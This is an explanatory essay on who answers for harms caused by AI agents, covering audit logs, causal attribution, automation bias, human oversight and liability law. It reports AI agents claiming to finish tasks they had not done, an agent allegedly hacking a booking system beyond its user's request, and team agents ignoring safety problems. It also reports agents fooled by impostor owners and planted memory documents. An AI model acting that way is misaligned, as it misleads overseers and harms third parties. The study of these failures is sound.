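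An activity log should come from the system the agent works in, not from the agent's own reports. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported completing a task when the computer's state showed they had not. But engineers usually keep system logs for debugging, as Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita*, and such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. An engineer looking for a bug hardly needs that information, but it matters a great deal when the software company and the office are arguing about who should pay.

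An identifier can link an agent to its owner, as a number plate does for a car. This is most useful when an agent has no obvious owner, like the one Leibo and colleagues imagine still running years after its owner's death. Shapira and colleagues cite proposals for identifiers that lead back to a person, and in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST named agent identity and authorisation among its priorities. But a displayed name does not prove identity, and some of the researchers' attacks worked because an agent accepted an impostor as its owner. An identifier also may not show who told an agent to act, even if it shows whose agent it was.

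A record of delegation helps trace a harmful action by showing what the agent was authorised to do. For example, the office might sign a statement that the agent may suspend payments of up to £800 until the end of March. If the agent stopped a payment of £900, the investigator would ask why the payment system allowed it. If it stopped one of £700, the office could not claim that the agent lacked the authority.

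But the signature can't show who else influenced the agent. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, someone who did not own an agent planted a document in its memory and could keep editing it from outside. The agent then shared the link to the document with another agent without being asked. All of this could have happened while both agents' permissions were valid.

### Replaying the accident

Du and Chen's Audita combines signed records with causal reconstruction. Every message between the people and machines in a system includes its author's signature, the earlier messages it acts on and its intended effect. Audita stores these messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

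After a harm, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of steps that would have prevented the harm if they had gone differently, and gives each set a grade:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of steps in the set, and $|W|$ is the number of other steps that the calculation has to hold fixed. A step scores 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the harm. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, preventing it means changing both, so each scores ½. Missing steps also count, such as an order to stop that nobody gave. Audita checks each result by running the system again with the steps changed.

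Finally, Audita compares what each party did with a list of duties registered beforehand. The result follows the four legal elements of negligence: duty, breach of duty, causation and harm. Audita can therefore report that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference. An investigator looking for a single culprit could easily get this wrong.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving mathematics problems. A planner set the work, three solvers attempted it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. They measured error as the distance between the responsibility a method reported and the true grades. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589, while Audita had an average error of 0.159, even without access to the correct answers.

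Du and Chen found that in 95% to 98% of failures with a single planted fault, the aggregator shared responsibility, because it had a duty to combine the answers properly and doing so would have prevented the wrong result. Even in this small team, blaming only one member would nearly always have missed another who was responsible. Du and Chen had expected most failures to be the fault of one solver.

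The second test used more than 1,000 simulated factory incidents, modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility without error in every type of incident. In 300 genuine accidents it blamed nobody, while language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. When the log had no signatures, forged entries caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 attempts, but they had no effect on the signed record.

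Du and Chen worked out the true answers using the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so the perfect score shows only that Audita applies the theory correctly, not that a court would agree with its verdicts. They have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on systems that companies use.

Audita's main strength also depends on being able to rerun the system exactly, which requires fixed models and settings. A company that rents its model from a provider may get only a statistical estimate. Most investigators have only ordinary logs, and when Du and Chen gave a reduced version of Audita only those, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time. The language-model judges were right between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time.

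Audita cannot detect anything that happens outside the record, such as a manager phoning the caseworker and telling her to approve everything by Friday. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita failed to trace some of the responsibility, but it did not shift any to innocent parties.

### Why a log cannot show who should have acted

Du and Chen also kept the facts of their incidents the same, including the logs and causes, and changed only the standard of duty. This reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases.

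In the claimant's case, the log might show that the caseworker approved the suspension without opening the payroll record. She was careless if the office had told her to compare the dates of birth, but she was following instructions if it had told her that the agent already did this. The log only records what she did, so the investigator will find what the office told her in training materials, contracts and emails.

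Omissions are especially hard to find, since a log normally has no entry for something that didn't happen. Du and Chen simulated accidents in which a machine started up and struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt. Every command in the record was proper. Audita correctly attributed all 74 incidents to the missing order, because the list of duties specified who should have given it. The language-model judges named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless their list of suspects included the party that had failed to give the order. In the claimant's case, the missing identity check might have been the responsibility of someone who never worked on her file and isn't named in the log.

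A party can also cause harm without being at fault. In 600 simulated attacks, insiders arranged events so that a party that had followed every rule became a real cause of the harm. Audita recorded that party as a cause but did not classify it as culpable, because it had broken no registered duty.

This protects people who follow the rules, but gives a great deal of power to whoever writes them. If the software company drew up the list of duties and left out testing for shared names, Audita would never find the company at fault for not testing. Du and Chen intend the results as evidence for courts, regulators and insurers, not as a replacement for legal judgement. A tribunal would have to ask who registered the duties and whether the list was reasonable. It would also want the list to date from before the harm, because afterwards each party has an interest in emphasising the other's duties.

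### From a stated reason back to the training data

A record of the agent's actions begins when someone puts it to work, but the cause of a harmful action may lie earlier, in the agent's training. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasons that models state to look for a connection between their training and their actions. It treats the AI as a "proxy actor", which gives a forum an account to examine but is not itself responsible for what it did. Responsibility stays with the people who chose the data, trained the model and set it up.

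Researchers took three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on short rules about fairness and cheating, which other researchers had drawn from online communities such as Reddit. They trained one version of each model on the original rules and another on self-interested opposites written by a language model. They then gave each version invented dilemmas, such as whether to tell a job candidate that a less qualified person had been chosen through favouritism.

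Two of the researchers read a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. With no moral instructions in the prompt, 85% of the reasons from the LLaMA model trained on the opposites were about self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The original LLaMA model's answers referred to safety rules in 40% of cases and to moral principles in another 40%. The Qwen model changed much less, and the Pixtral model's answers were often incoherent. The models also tended to reuse their training examples' words about self-interest and helpfulness.

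Nguyen and colleagues call this link an association, and their other results show that it is far from enough to trace a reason to its source. When they gave the original LLaMA model a prompt that encouraged self-interest, 85% of its reasons became self-interested too. When the prompt emphasised honesty and fairness, the model trained on the opposite values gave no self-interested reasons. A self-interested reason could therefore come from the developer's training or the deployer's instructions, and a reader could not tell which. Each of these percentages is also based on only about 20 answers.

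The researchers knew what they had changed in each model, whereas a tribunal would start with a letter and have to guess what had influenced the agent. Suppose the benefits agent's letters kept mentioning the need to protect public money. That might be a reason to examine the software company's training examples and the office's instructions, which the tribunal could order them to produce. Someone could then run the agent with and without each one to see what made the difference. The stated reason would have helped the investigators decide where to look, even if it was not a faithful account of the decision.

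### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which adds steps between a person and a harmful action. Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks. Two were programming tasks, one for prioritising patients who might have sepsis and one for recommending news, and the other ten involved writing consulting proposals.

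Teams of agents often acted less safely than single agents, and diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the difference. The term here describes how the agents behaved, not the formal property that Jiang and Naumov define. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems. When a problem appeared, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. More capable models were not clearly better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

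Making one agent the safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document specifying the safety requirements. Having the agents criticise each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help.

A safety lead that is an AI agent can't answer to the claimant. But if one agent is assigned to check identities, an investigator knows to look for that check in the log and can see whether it is missing. The office could assign responsibility to its staff in the same way by writing down, before the agent opens its first file, which manager must make sure the check works.

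## Does putting a human in charge supply someone who can answer?

If the office names a manager in advance, an investigator knows whom to question. Many rules on AI go further and require a person to oversee the system while it works. The idea is that someone who reviews what a system proposes, and can stop it, can also answer for what it does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. The deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26. These duties begin in December 2027 for benefits decisions.

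Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce harm, and it does not say that the overseer answers for whatever goes wrong. But the caseworker who approved the claimant's suspension is the obvious person to ask about it, because the office named her as someone who could stop it. Her answer will be worth little, though, if she never really examined what the agent proposed or could not have changed it.

### Missing what the machine misses

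People tend to follow an automated system instead of checking it, which is called automation bias. Much of the early research was about flying. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

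The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students with the aid underestimated how reliable it was. On average they thought it alerted them to about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The aid improved their overall performance to about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without it. So an office can have a good reason to use such a system even though its reviewers are bad at catching its mistakes.

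Recent experiments with AI show the same tendency. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a simulated hiring task in which participants showed little bias when they chose alone, but followed a severely biased AI system's recommendations about 90% of the time.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they could revise. Some teachers read that the score came from AI, and others that it came from a person. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, harsh scores stayed 22% further from a fair mark when they carried the AI label. The label made no significant difference for scores that were too lenient. A wrongful suspension is more like a harsh grade than a lenient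 one, so a reviewer who knows the decision came from AI may do less to correct it for the claimant.

Adding a second reviewer may not help. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. But in a flight simulation by Skitka's group, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

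Experiments give only partial support to the idea that reviewers will check more carefully if they have to answer for their decisions. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for the same things.

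Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, they had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

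The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared. Similarly, the caseworker might sincerely tell a tribunal that she remembers seeing a matching date of birth that was never on her screen. An overseer's account of a decision therefore needs checking against records, just as an AI system's does.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a warning much like one an employer might give. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, then do the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the more detailed pages.

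One group received basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and that they must check all the relevant information. A third read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

On the first job, the group that had read about errors opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages about applicants' backgrounds. The basic group opened eight and the responsible group ten, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who read the message about responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but unlike the pilots' own sense of accountability, this feeling did not go with more careful work.

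People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but the group warned about errors chose no better than the others. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, which could hide the effect of responsibility. With so few participants, they could also have missed a small effect.

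A much larger experiment looked at how offices arrange review work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven they scored were wrong. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

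The people who had to type a correction missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. *Bias in the Loop* also reports that people with a more negative attitude to AI and automation caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

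Rules that require reasons can make it easier to agree with the agent than to overrule it, even though they sound like accountability. Suppose the benefits office lets the caseworker approve a suspension with one click but asks her for a written explanation when she refuses one. The office would do better to require the same amount of work for either decision, such as entering the date of birth on both records.

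Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions helps explain the mixed results. Telling people that they are responsible creates few of those conditions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. An office that gives a reviewer two minutes per file affects how well she reviews.

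### How much of the decision is the reviewer's?

Even a reviewer with no automation bias may contribute very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's causal share in decisions that she makes with a machine. When the machine recommends and the person decides, her share is

$$\frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

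Here $Y$ is the machine's recommendation and $X$ is the person's decision. $H(X)$ is the entropy of her decisions, a measure of how uncertain an outsider would be about what she will decide. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the recommendation. If the recommendation always settles what she does, nothing remains and her share is 0. If it tells the outsider nothing about her decision, her share is 1. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability $p$, the entropy is

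$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose the benefits agent reviews 1,000 files and proposes 100 suspensions. The caseworker approves 99 and refuses one, and she never suspends a payment on her own initiative. When the agent proposes a suspension, there is a 1% chance that she will refuse, which gives an entropy of 0.081. When it doesn't propose one, her decision is certain and the entropy is 0. Overall she suspends 9.9% of payments, so $H(X)$ is 0.466. Her share is therefore

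$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.081 + 0.9 \times 0}{0.466} \approx 0.017$$

The office can truthfully say that a person makes the final decision on every suspension, but by this measure she contributes less than 2% of what determines those decisions.

The figure measures how far her decisions depart from the agent's recommendations, not how well she makes them, so it does not show that she was careless. She would have the same share if she had opened every payroll record, compared every date of birth and found that the agent was right 99 times. If she had instead tossed a coin and refused half of the proposed suspensions, her share would rise to about 35%, but her oversight would be no better. The figure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show what she contributed to the claimant's case.

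A small share can be the best one. Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational person would do if she knew how good the system was and wanted the same results. Her share should fall below 20% if the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling one kind of case from another, and close to zero if it is more than three times as good. Lang and colleagues' radiologist behaved much like this when he deferred to a system with a better record than his own.

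Real people interfere more. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory quality inspectors. The students used the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective, while a system also classified the item with a red or green signal. The researchers controlled how accurate the students and the system could be.

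| Student | System | Best share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students with the accurate system took nearly four times the share they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. People can rely on a system too much in one setting and too little in another, so this result need not conflict with the evidence of automation bias. These students also had to look at the rectangle every time, whereas Skitka's students could forget to look at a gauge.

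An office therefore cannot fix weak oversight by telling reviewers to disagree more often. Douer and Meyer argue that people have a significant share of responsibility only when they add something, such as information the system lacks or better judgement about what to do. A caseworker who can phone the claimant and ask where she works can add such information, but one who sees only the agent's summary can add little beyond her approval.

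### Moral crumple zones

A person in charge of an automated system can be blamed for its failure even if she had limited control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to the system takes the blame, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. Douer and Meyer add that designers often keep people in a system to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so.

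On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

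The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

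Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them, so Uber's share of the fault does not make Vasquez blameless. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself correctly for hours, which people do badly, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed a distracted operator. Elish's idea describes how the criminal law distributed the blame better than it describes how much control the operator had.

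The caseworker has less control than Vasquez had, because the agent's summary gave no sign that the payroll record belonged to someone else. If the office told the claimant that "a member of staff reviewed and approved this decision", the statement would be true, but the claimant would probably direct her anger at the wrong person.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and policymakers have tried to say what would make a person's control more than a formality. Their usual term is "meaningful human control", which became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out as follows:

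- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

The benefits agent fails the tracking condition. The office's reason for suspending a payment is that the claimant has earned more than she declared. If the payroll record is another woman's, that reason does not apply, but an agent that matches records by name suspends the payment anyway. A system can meet or fail the tracking condition whether or not anyone is watching it, so this idea of control differs from that of a person ready to intervene.

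A system can also track some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still drive in a way its owner would reject. Similarly, the agent could apply each suspension rule correctly and still leave hundreds of families unable to pay their rent.

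The caseworker does not satisfy the tracing condition if she does not know how the agent matches records. The manager who bought the agent might, but only if he asked how the matching works. In Uber's case, the people best placed to know what the software could not recognise presumably worked on the company's engineering teams, but the person who took the criminal blame was in the car. However, finding one knowledgeable engineer can formally satisfy the condition without settling who should speak to the people affected.

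### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues think reviewing individual actions cannot be enough for AI agents. An agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. If a person approves each one, there is little point in having an agent, and if she only looks at monthly totals, she may discover a harm long after it happened. They propose moving much of the person's work to before and after the agent acts.

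In their example, the leader of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence. It sorts messages, writes routine replies, arranges meetings and declines the less important ones. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Most of these are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader has a duty to supervise her students and would never have agreed to this pattern, though she might have approved each refusal on its own.

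Under the proposal, she first writes what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to her. She might write that students' requests take priority over journalists', and that the agent must ask before sending anyone an unpublished manuscript. The agent works within these limits, and afterwards she reads its record for patterns, revises the agenda and lets the agent start again.

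She does not have to think of every consideration at the start. Many come from her roles, since a supervisor owes students time and an employee must follow her institution's confidentiality rules. She notices others only when she sees what the agent did without them. She can still step in while the agent works, but the agenda specifies when the agent must call on her.

This requires designing the agent to take in rules with their reasons and exceptions, keep a record that a person can compare with those rules, and change its behaviour promptly when that person revises them. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure.

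| Failure | What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules left out something that the person's role required | The person who set the rules |
| Translation | The system could not turn adequate rules into a form the agent could use | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent did not keep to the rules in practice | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody read the record properly, or the system did not keep a readable one | The person who set the rules in the first case, the developer in the second |

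If the research leader never mentioned supervision, the week of declined meetings is a failure of specification. If she did mention it and the agent declined the students anyway, the developer has to explain why. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's view that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. On that view, she may still owe the students an answer when nothing in the table went wrong. She can explain the rules she set and why she thought them adequate, but not why the agent declined a particular meeting on Tuesday.

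The benefits office could use the same approach. A manager could write a rule that the agent must compare dates of birth before it proposes a suspension, and must pass the file to a caseworker if the dates differ or one is missing. The rule would apply to every file and would not depend on anyone staying alert. A claimants' group could criticise it before the agent stopped anyone's rent money. If the manager had left out the date-of-birth check, the claimant would know to ask him why.

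### An illusion of control

Written rules, inspection reports and lists of revisions look like control whether or not anyone is exercising it. Baum and colleagues raise this objection, and cite research on how a human reviewer can make a decision seem legitimate even if she did not really control it. They admit that their scheme could turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They argue that the pretence is easier to recognise if the rules include their reasons, if the record lets an inspector look for patterns, and if the person in charge has to answer whether or not she went through the formalities, although none of these measures can prevent it.

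The evidence on automation bias strengthens the objection. The person inspecting the record is again checking a machine that is usually right, often with the help of a machine-written summary. Baum and colleagues say researchers still need to study the point at which inspectors lose their vigilance. Nobody has yet tested whether people who set rules in advance prevent more harm than people who approve actions one at a time.

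They also limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. In the benefits office, lawmakers decide who is entitled to what, senior managers set savings targets, and the manager writes the agent's rules within those constraints. If the targets left no time for comparing dates of birth, he could answer for the missing rule only by pointing to the people above him. He might then be in a moral crumple zone himself, like the caseworker below him.

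Baum and colleagues accept that their view implies a delay: if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet meet its requirements, people should wait to deploy them. They think current agents fall short, and point to Shapira and colleagues' finding that agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An inspector who relied on such reports would be comparing the rules with actions the agent had not taken.

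To check whether the office's oversight was real, a tribunal could ask for the earlier versions of the rules and the date and findings of each inspection. If the staff had recorded thousands of file inspections without ever changing the rules, either the first version was unusually good or the staff had not been reading the files.

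## Can the law assign the loss without a justification from the AI?

If the claimant only wants to recover the charge for her late rent, she may not need to know why the benefits office's agent suspended her payment. A tribunal could spend months finding out how carefully the office supervised the agent, and she would still owe the charge. Although dogs and boilers cannot explain what they do, courts have long made people pay for the harm caused when a dog attacks or a boiler explodes.

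There are four main ways to make someone pay for harm that an AI system causes.

| Route | What the victim must prove | Where the AI's own reasons could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused her loss | As a clue to what people should have prevented |
| Product liability | A product was defective and caused a kind of harm that the law covers | As a clue to the defect |
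| Employer-like liability | The agent did something wrongful while doing its deployer's work | In showing which task it was working on |
| Strict liability | The system caused the harm | Only if the cause is in dispute |

In a negligence case, only people's reasons count. A court would ask why the software company released the agent without testing it on claimants who share a name. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the maker was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while norms of reasonable practice are still forming.

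The AI's opacity may be less of an obstacle. Another law professor, Anat Lior, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from that without examining the vehicle's data. The claimant's case is less obvious, because the agent is sometimes right to suspend a payment. But once someone notices that the payroll record has another woman's date of birth, nobody needs the agent's account to see that a verification step was missing.

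### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. When he applied, the airline refused, because its policy required him to ask before the flight. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, reports that the airline then argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

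In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of these findings concerned how the chatbot came to make the statement. It was enough that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (decision quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

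German courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible when their company's chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court did not accept that the chatbot was a third party, and it considered the chatbot's training data irrelevant. The doctors may still appeal. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling against Grok's operator after the chatbot falsely said that an association received government funding.

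A Chinese user, by contrast, lost his case in January 2026. In June 2025 a man named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise. It also treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had harmed him, as Sixth Tone explains.

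The two cases can be reconciled because Moffatt had bought a ticket based on what the chatbot told him, whereas Liang could not show a loss. Liang recovered nothing even though his chatbot had explicitly accepted liability and named the court.

### Blaming the AI in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

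The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, so the law was a precaution. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an automated system had behaved. The final text largely addresses that worry, since defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else.

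Those exceptions still let defendants dispute who is liable. If the claimant's case arose in California, the office could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but it could blame the software company. The company could reply that nobody could have foreseen the mix-up, which is the legal form of the responsibility gap argument's premise about foresight. AB 316 rules out blaming the AI, but it does not decide which of the people and companies involved must pay.

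### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, goes further for some kinds of harm. It counts software as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still governs older ones.

A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

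- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union explains how this applies to AI in the directive's introductory notes. A victim who says that her case is too difficult to prove does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics. A product that lacks the logs the law requires counts as breaking the safety rules. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So a victim can win even if the AI gives no reason for its actions, and a company's failure to provide information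 can count against it.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Member states can restrict this defence.

The larger limitation is that the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted the only copies of her family photographs might have a claim. PocketOS would not, because it is a company and lost business data. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

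The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people obtain evidence and prove causation in lawsuits based on fault, including those over some losses that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.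 But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, and a fine does not compensate the person who was harmed.

### An employee or a tool?

An employer usually pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues for treating AI agents the same way. If a company would be liable for a human writer's mistakes, or bound by a contract its human agent signed, it should be equally liable or bound when it uses AI instead.

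This fits the benefits office, which chose the agent, gave it work and saves money by using it. A technical difficulty is that an employer pays for an employee's legal wrong, and an AI system has no legal duties to breach. A court could get round this by asking whether a caseworker who did the same thing would have been negligent. A caseworker who matched payroll records by name alone would surely have been negligent.

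The comparison is weaker for ordinary users. Axios mentions an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. It was working for the user, much as a delivery driver who knocks down a fence is working for an employer. But the user could do very little to train the agent, whereas an employer can train a driver. The company that built the agent could more easily have prevented the hacking.

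Amazon relied on a law against unauthorised access to computers to obtain an order barring Perplexity, an AI company, from letting its browser's assistant use Amazon's store on behalf of customers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court did so because, on the facts before it, the user "accesses" the site and the AI is only a tool.

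The court did not extend that reasoning to every kind of harm, which would have left users paying for many losses. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, the court set up no general system of liability for AI agents, left open whether a developer could be liable under tort law, and did not rule out that a developer might control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access.

### Why criminal law is harder

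Civil liability mostly transfers money, but a criminal conviction also condemns the person. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must therefore prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind, such as intending the harm or knowingly risking it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how AI agents can separate the guilty act from the guilty mind.

In an old English case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife was innocent, but Saunders was guilty of murder because the law treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as the one who committed it.

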